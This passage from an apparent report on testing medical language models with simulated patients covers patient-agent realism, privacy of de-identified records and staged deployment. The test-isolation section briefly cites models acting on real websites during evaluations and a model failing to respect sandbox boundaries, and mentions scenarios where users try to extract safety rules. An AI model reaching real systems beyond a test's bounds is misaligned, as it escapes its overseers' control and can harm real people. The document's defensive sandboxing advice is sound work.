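*The Average Patient* (2026) suggests that unanimity among simulated users may have a more general cause than a quirk of one prompt. The researchers had 17 language models fill in questionnaires as psychiatric patients and compared the answers, item by item, with those of real respondents. Their main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Answers run from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 27. The main set of human PHQ-9 answers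 came from a US health survey of 41,714 adults.

They compared forms with the same total, because people can arrive at a total in very different ways. These four forms are invented:

| Respondent | Answers to the nine items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 18 |
| Person B | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 18 |
| Simulated patient C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 18 |
| Simulated patient D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1 | 18 |

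The item-by-item differences add up to a distance of 12 between the two people and 2 between the two simulated patients. The researchers measured variation as the average of this distance over pairs of forms with the same total. Across the questionnaires where they could estimate it, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated ones.

Among those with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, at least 99% of simulated patients had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of real people. According to the researchers, this happens because a model told only a diagnosis and a severity gives each symptom the level typical of that description. A "moderate" patient then scores 2 on all nine items, for a total of 18, although moderate depression on this scale means a total of 10 to 14. The simulated moderate patients had a median total of 17.

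The models playing an injured student answered "not at all" at most 0.37 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals. To check whether anyone pretending to be ill would do the same, the researchers used data on 39 uninjured students who had been asked to feign the after-effects of an injury for money. Those students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the genuinely injured students. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

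#### What uniform patients hide

A model that assesses depression should identify which symptoms a patient lacks. The researchers tested one on simulated patients who had each received a real person's answers as private background. These patients lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, and the model got 96% to 98% of symptoms right. Marking every symptom as present would have scored 81%. On simulated patients given only a severity level, who had almost every symptom, that method would have done just as well as the model.

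Larger models, more elaborate personas and a reminder that people differ all left the patients too uniform. Real answer profiles restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews, which is a good reason to build patient agents from recorded encounters. But an agent may still drift toward the typical patient when it has to improvise details missing from the record, much as the gatekeepers in the hindsight audit drifted toward typical laboratory results.

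Most of the comparison groups were survey respondents rather than patients in treatment, but the pattern also appeared in a clinical sample of 2,359 older adults in rural China.

#### Patients who improve too fast

Simulated patients also change too quickly over a conversation. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven language models with two published methods for simulating depressed patients and compared the results with human conversations. Each patient message was labelled by whether the speaker was stuck in a problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing change. In the human conversations, the share of messages labelled as stuck stayed above 40% throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated patients had mostly stopped being stuck by about the third turn, and their mood improved soon afterwards.

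A tested model could get credit for this improvement without causing it. The human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted, so the comparison can't show exactly how slowly real patients change. But 20 mental health professionals largely agreed with the benchmark's ranking of simulators, which suggests that people who know such patients can see the differences.

### Patients who have already decided what is wrong

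Many people come to a consultation with an explanation in mind. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes an experiment on 1,273 MedQA cases in which a patient agent either gave a neutral account or argued for a wrong diagnosis. The researchers chose the wrong diagnosis most likely to mislead from the exam's answer options. The biased patient still mentioned the facts that contradicted this diagnosis but played them down. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model picked one of the four options.

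| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

GPT-4o mini was 3.3 points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro with a neutral patient and 18.3 points behind with a biased one, so a test limited to neutral patients would have missed most of the difference between them.

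The researchers also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, which they take as a sign of conformity. That figure is weak evidence by itself, and the drops in accuracy are more convincing. With three wrong options, random errors would match the belief a third of the time, and the researchers had deliberately picked the most tempting wrong option as the belief.

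Much of the harm seems to have occurred when the models weighed the evidence. For most models, accuracy with biased patients rose by about 10 to 39 points when o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave the final answer based on the finished conversation. Some of that gain may have come from o1-mini being better at the exam.

All of these models are old, and the biased patients were simulated too. GPT-4o mini played them and was told to keep the belief throughout, whereas a real patient might drop it after one good explanation. The experiment shows that a patient's attitude can change a model's diagnosis, but not how often this happens in clinics. Matos and colleagues tested a milder influence, communication style, using patterns drawn from real conversations. They gave 1,164 clinician-graded cases to four language models through five patient personas, and found that style alone could significantly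 change how urgent a model judged a case to be.

### Can the ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

Someone choosing between two models may need only a correct ranking, not accurate percentages. In the hindsight audit, richer case texts raised every model's score but hardly changed the ranking, and a lenient simulator might do the same. The coefficients from Bean and colleagues don't rule out that simulated patients could rank models correctly, because they measure whether the same scenarios were hard for people and simulated users, not whether the same models did well with both. The study compared only three models, and people performed about equally badly with all of them, so there was hardly any ranking to predict.

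The experiment with biased patients gives the defense some support. Although accuracy fell by very different amounts, 13 of the 15 pairs of models kept their order. But both sets of patients were simulated, and comparisons with human rankings come mostly from outside medicine.

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for mathematics tutoring or document writing. They then replaced the people with simulated users and compared the ratings. With a simple prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Adding a profile of each user's habits and knowledge raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

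Two details weaken these results as evidence about ranking models. The correlations cover 27 groups, each combining a model with a difficulty level or document type, so some of the agreement may arise because hard problems get low ratings whichever model helped. Dou and colleagues also extracted the profiles from the same human conversations the simulator was meant to replace. A tester who has never seen the real user would not have that information.

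*EIBench* (2026) tests how well models handle a user's emotions, and compares two simulators' rankings of the models with a human ranking. The simulators' rankings correlated with each other at 0.93, after the researchers removed the models that each simulator would have scored in its own favor. Their correlations with the human ranking were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70, and a few models moved several places. Two simulators can therefore differ from people in the same ways, so testing with a second patient agent can't replace testing with people.

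#### When the error is uneven

The defense assumes that the simulator inflates all models' scores about equally. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on a benchmark of customer-service tasks and found that simulated users generally made the tasks too easy. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used retail tasks from the same benchmark and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated the tested system's performance on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones. A model that leads mainly because it is better at hard tasks could lose that lead in such a test.

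The error also varied between groups. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A ranking of models that is right for patients on average could therefore be wrong for the patients a particular clinic serves.

Training adds another kind of unevenness, because a model can adapt to the simulator it trained with. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained assistants with different simulators and then had people use them. Tests on unfamiliar simulators reproduced the gap between assistants that appeared with people. A developer who trains with one patient agent should therefore reserve others for testing.

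The closest medical comparison is *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same 60 scenarios with simulated patients and with psychiatrists playing the patients, using the same automatic scoring. The model trained in the simulator beat its untrained version in both settings, with an average lead of 0.34 points with simulated patients and 0.21 with psychiatrists, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leads in individual scenarios barely correlated between the two settings (0.14). These results support using the simulator to decide which version is better overall, but give little reason to trust it to identify which patients benefit. With only two models, a random ranking would also be correct half the time.

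#### Exposing failures

A simulator can help find failures even if its scores and rankings are wrong. If a model sends home a simulated man with signs of a heart attack, the test has shown that the model can make that mistake. The man need not be typical. The tester only needs to confirm that a real patient could have said the same things and that the patient agent did not cause the error with a false denial.

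A model that makes no dangerous mistakes with 500 uniform simulated patients may still make them with people, because it may have faced the same few situations over and over. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the contradictory advice about a brain hemorrhage came to light because different people happened to phrase the problem differently. The biased and hard-to-interview simulated patients are useful because they also put the model in situations that a cooperative simulated patient never creates.

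### A paired study

A direct test of whether models rank in the same order on simulated patients as on real ones would use both versions of the same patients. People about to see a doctor would first talk to one of several models, chosen at random. The doctor would then see them as usual, without the model's output. Test builders would turn the doctor's record of the visit into a patient agent, and every model would interview that agent. They should not build the agent from the patient's conversation with the model, because it would then have answers mainly to the questions that model asked.

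The analysis would compare differences between models. Suppose model A correctly diagnoses 85% of the simulated patients and model B 78%. If A then correctly diagnoses 72% of the people and B 66%, the simulation overestimated accuracy by 12 to 13 points but nearly matched the gap between the models. If A instead diagnosed 66% of the people and B 70%, the simulation would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

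Testing with people makes the study expensive because each model needs a separate group of patients. The researchers would need about 1,100 patients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 75% accuracy, or about 290 for a difference between 80% and 70%. They would also need more than a few models, because chance alone would put three models in the right order one time in six, but six models only one time in 720.

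A third arm, with trained actors playing the same cases, would help to explain any disagreement. If the models scored the same with actors as with patients, but differently with agents, the agent software would be the likely cause. If scores with actors and agents agreed but differed from scores with patients, the problem would more likely lie in the case files, which both actors and agents had used. Reviewers who didn't know which conversations were simulated could also list the serious failures in every arm, then count how many of the failures with patients had already appeared with agents.

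Recruiting enough people for a paired study is feasible. *SymptomAI* (2026) reports 13,917 conversations in which members of the public discussed their own symptoms with a language model. The researchers compared the model's suggestions with the diagnoses participants said they had later received from a health professional. A paired study would also need participants' medical records to confirm their diagnoses and build the patient agents.

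## Protecting the people in the records and keeping the test apart from live care

The risk to patients whose visits are replayed is a loss of privacy. A model that misses a patient's gallstones in the test does the patient no harm, because the care ended years ago. But test builders, and sometimes an outside company, read what the patient told a doctor in confidence, and a careless release could let strangers identify the patient. The tested model's tools create another danger, because a model that can order scans and send messages in a test could also do so in a working hospital if somebody connected it to the wrong system.

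### Permission to use the records

Patients rarely consent to the use of their records in a particular test, since most of the records existed before anyone planned it. Tracing hundreds of thousands of former patients would be impractical, and those who replied might not be typical. For MIMIC-IV, the hospital's ethics board waived informed consent and approved sharing the data, according to the documentation for version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Boards usually grant such waivers because the research doesn't affect anyone's care and the researchers don't see names, so the case for a waiver depends on the privacy safeguards working.

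There is some evidence that patients would approve. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which describes the database's free-text notes, cites studies in which people were broadly willing to share their data, including notes, for the common good. Those studies date from 2017 to 2020, before language models could use a discharge summary to simulate a patient in conversation, and general willingness to share data does not mean that any particular patient has consented.

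### Removing identifiers

Under the "Safe Harbor" rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, dates and record numbers. This is fairly mechanical for tables. MIMIC-IV replaces patient numbers with random ones, puts everyone over 89 into a single age group and omits dates of death more than a year after the last discharge. It also shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount, so two people who seem to have arrived on the same day probably didn't.

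Identifiers can appear anywhere in free text. For the notes, Johnson and colleagues combined a set of rules with a neural network and replaced whatever either one flagged with three underscores. Earlier work had found that this approach caught 99.9% of identifiers in radiology reports, and a manual review of discharge summaries found none left. But the database has 2.3 million radiology reports, so if each had originally contained one identifier, about 2,300 would remain.

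Combining two methods is sensible because either can fail badly on unfamiliar notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

Removing too much text is also a problem for a test, because the deleted words may name symptoms or drugs. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) measured both missed identifiers and wrongly removed text in 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes.

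| Method | Marked identifiers removed | Deletions that matched a marked identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| General-purpose name finder plus patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed PII, a model trained for the task | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |

The general-purpose name finder did so much damage because it wrongly labeled medications, diagnoses and body parts as names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, 61 of them local, such as the hospital's abbreviation "TCH" or a building name. When the researchers added such categories to the prompt, misses of this kind fell from 61 to 13.

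The human annotators also missed identifiers. The language models deleted 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and these counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of these deletions, taken from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and judged all of them to be genuine identifiers. Those notes were not a random sample, so the models may have been wrong to delete more of the remaining items. Still, a manual review that finds no remaining identifiers provides limited reassurance, because the reviewers may overlook the same ones as the software.

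Even with every direct identifier removed, a record can identify someone through an unusual combination of facts. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of discharge data from Washington State that had no names or addresses but did include the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. Researchers matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records. This would be hard to do for a 61-year-old man with gallstones, but much easier for a child with a rare cancer or anyone whose accident made the local paper.

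### Who may see the records, and on what terms

Because de-identification is imperfect, PhysioNet, the online platform for medical research data that distributes MIMIC-IV, also controls who can read the database. Applicants must complete training and name a reference. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned of significant delays in reviewing applications because of staffing changes. Since July 2025, it has blocked certain datasets for users in or affiliated with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, to comply with a US rule on sensitive personal data. These controls protect patients but reduce the number of people who can check a published result.

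Approved users then sign PhysioNet's data use agreement. They promise not to try to identify any person or institution and not to share their access. If they find a leftover identifier, they must report where it is. They also agree to use the data only for lawful scientific research, so a company could use the records in a study of its model but shouldn't assume it may build them into a product. These obligations continue even if the agreement ends.

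The restrictions also apply to what researchers make from the records. In *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet tells researchers to treat derived datasets and models as sensitive and to share them, if at all, on PhysioNet under the original agreement. That would include a world model trained on the records and the case files a patient agent uses. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, shared the structured tables they made from 300,720 discharge summaries this way. Sample conversations in a paper also need care, because the patient agent's replies repeat parts of a real person's record.

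### Sending records to a model provider

Many of the strongest language models run only on their provider's servers, so testing them sends details from patients' records outside the hospital, even if the patient agent runs on the hospital's own computers. For example, when the agent mentions that it takes amlodipine, the externally hosted model receives a line from a patient's record.

In April 2023, PhysioNet told researchers in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* that the MIMIC data use agreement barred them from sending the data through the interfaces of companies such as OpenAI. It suggested using services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI instead, with human review of the data switched off.

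The current rule is in PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), its latest notice on the subject as of late November 2026. PhysioNet no longer suggests particular services and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure it doesn't retain the data, and PhysioNet tells them to also verify that it doesn't train on the data or let staff read it. They shouldn't use a service if they can't verify how it handles the data. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may keep text in logs or temporary storage.

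The notice is not entirely clear, because it repeats that the agreement forbids sending the data to third parties through such interfaces, then sets conditions for doing so. The most natural reading is that a service meeting every condition is acceptable, but a cautious researcher could reasonably avoid all such services. Practice varies. Schwethelm and colleagues sent discharge-summary text to Google's Gemini models through a cloud service with zero data retention. For HindAudit, their audit of hindsight leakage, Zhu and colleagues ran every model on a server that only credentialed project members could use, and only aggregate statistics left it.

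A model's brand name is a poor guide to whether it is suitable for patient records, because the same company may offer it under several contracts. Columbia University's medical center, for example, approves Gemini for sensitive data in its enterprise cloud but not in the university's ordinary Google Workspace, according to CUIMC IT's *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC*. Palacios and colleagues, whose notes still contained identifiers, used Amazon's cloud under a business associate agreement, which HIPAA requires before an outside company handles such data for a hospital. The agreement prohibited keeping the text or training on it.

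Processing records locally protects privacy best but rules out models that run only on their provider's servers. A tester who needs to compare those models can arrange a suitable contract or use invented cases, as Kozlova and colleagues did.

### Charts, transcripts and voices

The form of the record affects both how easily someone could recognize the patient and how much useful material the safeguards destroy.

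| Record | What can identify the patient | What protection costs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chart tables | Dates, record numbers, rare diagnoses | Little, since intervals and results survive |
| Chart notes | Names, places and local abbreviations in the text | Some dates and clinical words, and the social history |
| Transcript | All of these, plus family, work and personal stories | Some of the patient's own wording |
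| Voice recording | The voice itself, even without any names | The sound of the patient, if the audio has to stay private |

The information lost in de-identification is easiest to see in the MIMIC notes. Schwethelm and colleagues found 24 distinct sections in the discharge summaries. Eight, including name and date of birth, were completely blank. The software had also removed harmless clinical terms and parts of headings. "Discharge ___" could introduce either the patient's condition or their destination, and the researchers had to settle 5,461 unclear cases by hand. Most of the medical content survived, including symptoms, findings and treatments. But a date in the text becomes three underscores, while the same date in a table is only shifted. If a note mentions a scan on "___", a test builder may be unable to tell whether the scan happened before or after the patient arrived.

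Removing the social history affects diagnosis more directly. This section usually covers smoking, alcohol, work and living arrangements, and it can easily identify someone. Zhu and colleagues list its removal as one reason their presentation-time version may understate what a doctor could have known. A user reported in 2023, in the code repository run by MIT-LCP, the MIT laboratory behind MIMIC, that the missing section made automated medical coding challenging.

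In the invented case, the man's two glasses of wine a week would probably be removed from the patient agent's file. If the agent denied everything missing from its file, it would say that he doesn't drink. That would do little harm here, but an agent playing a heavy drinker with pancreatitis would give the same answer, and the tested model would lose an important clue to the cause. A test builder can reduce this problem by marking the removed sections, so that the agent declines to answer questions about them instead of answering no, and by not scoring those questions.

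Transcripts are harder to anonymize because patients mix personal details with medical ones. A patient might say in one sentence that her daughter teaches at the village school and that the pain began at her brother's funeral. A neighbor could recognize her from these details, even though they include no names or numbers. Deleting the sentence would also remove when the pain began. Replacing the details with invented ones keeps the conversation natural and makes any real name that was missed harder to spot among the false ones. But if the patient's job caused the illness, changing it could change the diagnosis.

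Removing the names from a recording leaves the voice, which friends or voice-matching software might recognize. In March 2026, PhysioNet said that its Bridge2AI-Voice datasets, which link voices to health information, contain only features derived from the audio. Researchers who want the raw recordings need approval from their institution and must apply to a separate committee. Derived features may be enough for a program that classifies voices, but a patient agent can't speak with them. A test builder could have a synthetic voice read the transcript instead, but the tested model would then miss signs such as slurred words or a struggle for breath, which might matter more than the patient's answer.

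### Keeping the test away from live care

Even when the records are protected, a tested model could affect people outside the test. If the model orders a CT scan for the man in the invented case, a copy of the record system like MIRA's only searches his file. But if the same software held a password for the live system, the order could reach a real radiology department. The copy should therefore have its own accounts and no connection to the services that carry out orders or deliver messages. An instruction telling the model that it is in a simulation isn't enough, because the model may not follow it correctly.

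Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described models acting on real websites during evaluations, which shows why a test must give the model no way to reach real people.

In a de-identified record, three underscores may replace the patient's phone number. A model arranging a follow-up may then make up a number, which could belong to a stranger. Test builders can fill these gaps with phone numbers and email domains reserved for fiction and examples. As a further barrier, they can block all network traffic except the connection to the tested model, which also stops the model from looking up published cases.

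A log should record every order, message and attempted connection, including any that the system blocked. Otherwise a tester may never learn that a model tried to contact somebody. The log contains parts of patients' records, so it needs the same protection as the case files. Testers also need to keep the log so that people can check the results later.

A company that both tests and sells a model needs the same separation. Kozlova and colleagues kept the cases and scoring rules in separate modules from the product patients use, to reduce the risk that reference answers would influence real consultations. With recorded encounters, this separation would also help keep one patient's history out of another patient's conversation. It protects the test too, because a product with access to the answers could score well without diagnosing anything.

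Before the first run, a tester can check these barriers by taking the model's place inside the test system and trying to text a colleague's phone, open an outside website and place an order for a dummy patient in the live hospital system. Each attempt should fail and appear in the log. The tester should repeat the check after every software update and before real patients take part under supervision, when some of the blocked connections may have to open.

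## Steps from simulation to supervised contact with patients

A model tested only on patient agents has not yet talked to anyone its mistakes could hurt. Developers usually bring it closer to real patients in stages, each riskier than the one before. A good result at one stage justifies only moving to the next, not general use, so the last two columns of the table matter most.

| Stage | Who could be harmed | Main protection | What it can show | What to require before moving on |
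|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patients | Nobody under care, though a leak could expose former patients | De-identified records and no link to live systems | Errors of questioning and reasoning across thousands of cases | Few dangerous errors with several patient agents, and clinicians have read the worst conversations |
| Clinicians or actors playing patients | The role-players, if a scene distresses them | Invented illnesses, consent and the freedom to stop | Whether the model can interview a human being | Blinded clinicians judge the interviews safe, and every known type of failure has a safeguard |
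| Silent trial | Patients, if the output reaches their doctors or if nobody acts on a correct warning | Storage that the care team cannot see | Accuracy on the clinic's own mix of patients | Accuracy holds up in each large group of patients |
| Supervised use | The patients who take part | A clinician who can step in, and ordinary care afterwards | Whether patients and staff can use the system, and its common failures | No unexplained serious event among enough patients to make a high rate unlikely |
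| Controlled trial | Patients in either group | An independent committee that can stop the trial | Whether patients do better than with usual care | Before routine use, a benefit that outweighs the harm and a plan for continued monitoring |

*DxDirector* is an example of the first stage. In this test, based on inpatient records from a Chinese hospital, two GPT-4o agents repeat the recorded behavior of patients and specialists.

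### Psychiatrists in the role of patients

The psychiatric intake study by Schmidgall and colleagues, which Google released in October 2026, is a detailed example of the second stage. An intake is a first interview, and psychiatry often has no scan or blood test to make up for a poor one. The researchers trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by trial and error on simulated interviews. The trained and original versions had the same instructions and tools.

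Thirty-two board-certified psychiatrists played the patients by text chat, so no real patient used an unvalidated system. The researchers chose psychiatrists over ordinary actors because the role required clinical judgement. Each role sheet listed facts that the patient should reveal only in response to the right question or once the patient trusted the model enough, and the psychiatrist decided at each turn whether either condition was met.

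Each psychiatrist played the same patient to both versions, 48 hours apart and in random order, without knowing which was which. This produced 60 matched pairs of conversations. Fifteen other psychiatrists, who also didn't know which version they were reading, graded the transcripts. The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7%.

| Measure | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
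| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Good communication habits shown | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Inappropriate treatment recommended | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Clinical details invented | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Training raised the model's clinical skills score to just above 3, which means "satisfactory". The treatment it recommended was still inadequate in more than half of its conversations. No psychiatrist played the clinician for comparison, so the study shows that the training helped but not how close the model came to a professional.

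The trained version also interviewed for much longer, with a median of 60 turns against 8. A psychiatrist who played the same patient twice almost certainly noticed this, and may have guessed which version was the trained one. Length alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the independent graders saw one transcript at a time and the score gains were only weakly related to the extra length. A more basic limitation is that the psychiatrists, who know what a textbook case sounds like, may have described symptoms in a more orderly way than patients would. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend testing with professional standardized patients next, and then with real patients.

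#### Changing the judge, then the patient

The researchers scored the 60 scenarios in three ways, and comparing the results shows how much a purely automatic test would have exaggerated the gain. In this table, the lead is the average difference between the two versions divided by how much that difference varied across scenarios.

| Who played the patient | Who graded | Standardized lead of the trained version |
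|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Judge model | 1.48 |
| Patient agent | Judge model | 2.11 |

The apparent effect doubled when a model replaced the human graders, and grew again when simulated patients replaced the human ones. The judge model came from the same family as the model that scored interviews during training, so the trained version had been trained to score well with a very similar judge. When an OpenAI model graded a larger set of simulated interviews instead, the trained version's lead shrank by about 40%.

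The judge was also poor at picking the better interview. Its scores correlated moderately with the psychiatrists' scores for each version (0.57 to 0.58). But it preferred the trained version in 55 of the 60 pairs, including all 14 in which the psychiatrists did not. The judge and the psychiatrists agreed on 68.3% of pairs, slightly less than the 72.2% expected by chance given how often each preferred the trained version.

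The trained version's interviews with the patient agent shrank from 60 turns to 16. It had trained with this same agent, and the training had penalized interviews of 30 turns or more. Its interviews with the psychiatrists were longer, perhaps because they gave up information more slowly or because they used a different chat interface, but the study cannot separate the two causes. A developer who had seen only the simulated interviews would have badly underestimated how long a real one might take.

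#### Failures that a filter cannot catch

For a larger safety test, the researchers returned to software patients and created 256 scenarios designed to make the model fail. Some patients hid a crisis behind a harmless complaint, and others pressed for a drug that would endanger them. Training reduced unsafe treatment recommendations from 6.2% to 0.8% and missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%. It also reduced failures to send a patient in immediate danger to urgent care (under-triage) from 30.5% to 12.9%, or 33 of the 256 scenarios.

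The 12.9% doesn't predict how often the model would fail with ordinary patients, because the scenarios were unusually hard. It could also understate how often the model misses a real emergency. It is a share of all 256 scenarios, and some of those covered risks that need not involve an emergency, such as a user trying to extract the system's safety rules.

The next step depends on how the model fails. Software can block a dangerous prescription because the drug's name appears in the model's reply, but it has nothing to block when the model never asks about suicidal thoughts. Even in 127 other, less hostile simulated intakes, the trained version left out at least one critical question 60.6% of the time. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore want safeguards outside the model, such as a checklist that keeps the interview open until the model has covered safety, a live monitor for missed warning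 signs, and a clinician who checks the result. They support only clinician-supervised use. Repeating the 256 scenarios with those safeguards running would be a reasonable condition for starting it.

### AMIE and the patient actors

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), another Google system, has gone further and been used with real patients. It was first tested with actors playing patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared its diagnostic interviews with those of 20 primary care physicians in 159 scenarios. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether it could also look after a patient over several visits. *Nature* published this second study in June 2026, but the results first appeared in March 2025 in a preprint, *Towards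 Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025).

Twenty-one actors played 100 scenarios, each with three visits about two days apart. The same actor went through each scenario once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, both times by text chat. The scenarios introduced new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment between visits. The scenario writers could make these up in advance, whereas a recorded encounter has no such information for a treatment the patient never had.

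Specialists who didn't know who had written each plan judged 88% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 74% of the physicians'. The difference was no longer statistically significant at later visits. AMIE's clearest advantage was in the precision of its treatment recommendations. Palepu and colleagues report that these were precise enough in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the visit, compared with 67% to 70% for the physicians.

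These results depend on the physicians having worked as they normally would. In the review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), a referee who read some of the conversations doubted this. In one case, the physician jumped to rheumatoid arthritis without asking more questions. The referee also tried AMIE and found that it asked many questions, like a medical student, instead of the few that would narrow down the diagnosis. This is one reader's view of a few conversations, but as in the MIRA study, physicians in a simulation may take less care than in their own clinics, which would make AMIE look better by comparison.

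### Running on live cases in silence

Actors follow scripts for illnesses that someone chose to include, whereas a silent trial tests the system on whichever patients come to the clinic. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives this as the main argument for "shadow mode", its term for a silent trial, because old training data may not match the patients and working methods of the clinic where the system will run.

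It is simple to test a program that reads the chart without affecting care. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital ran a model for six months that predicted, at each of 1,052 admissions, how long the child would stay. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, so they didn't influence anyone's decisions. The researchers later compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

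A language model can propose diagnoses in shadow mode, where its output does not affect care. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* reports a similar test, although it concerns treatment and used 493 past admissions. The paper calls this a retrospective shadow-mode evaluation and recommends a live one next, followed by a trial with clinicians supervising. Using past cases is safer than running the model live, but it cannot show whether the data will arrive on time or whether the software will fail on a busy night.

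*ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026), a prospective feasibility study, found that ChatGPT-4 recorded histories well and agreed moderately with the doctors on diagnosis, but leaned toward admitting patients and ordering more tests. A silent trial should look for this sort of problem. The tendency does no harm while the output stays hidden, but in use it could fill beds and scanners that sicker patients need.

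A silent trial works poorly for a history-taking model, because asking a patient questions is already an intervention. If the model only listens while a doctor conducts the interview, the trial is a live version of open-loop replay and does not test the model's own questions. The published studies of AMIE go from actors to real patients under supervision, without a silent trial in between. An intermediate design would let patients talk to the model but hide its conclusions from them and their doctors. Even then, a question about cancer could frighten a patient, so a clinician would need to be available.

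A silent trial also needs a rule for what to do when the model identifies an urgent problem that the doctors have missed. If a heart attack warning stays hidden, for example, the patient could die. One solution is to have a clinician outside the team review urgent warnings as they appear and contact the doctors when one seems justified. The researchers should report those cases separately because the model influenced the patients' care.

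### A hundred patients at a Boston clinic

From April to November 2025, AMIE interviewed real patients at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

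#### The supervision

One of seven physicians watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop it in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. The researchers also paused recruitment after the first ten patients, reviewed all the data including the transcripts, and continued without changing the protocol.

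No supervisor stopped a conversation, but on three occasions one added something. One supervisor checked the patient's symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. "Zero safety stops" is therefore accurate, but AMIE didn't manage every conversation alone. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, where an omission would be most dangerous without a supervisor.

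The appointment was meant to be a second safeguard but was less reliable than the first. The doctors returned 60 surveys about the visits and reported in 16 that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. A study that relies on the doctor to catch errors should include a check that the doctor has opened the transcript.

#### The diagnoses

Two patients did not attend their appointments. For the other 98, three physicians reviewed the chart eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions.

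| Position of the final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 | 90% |

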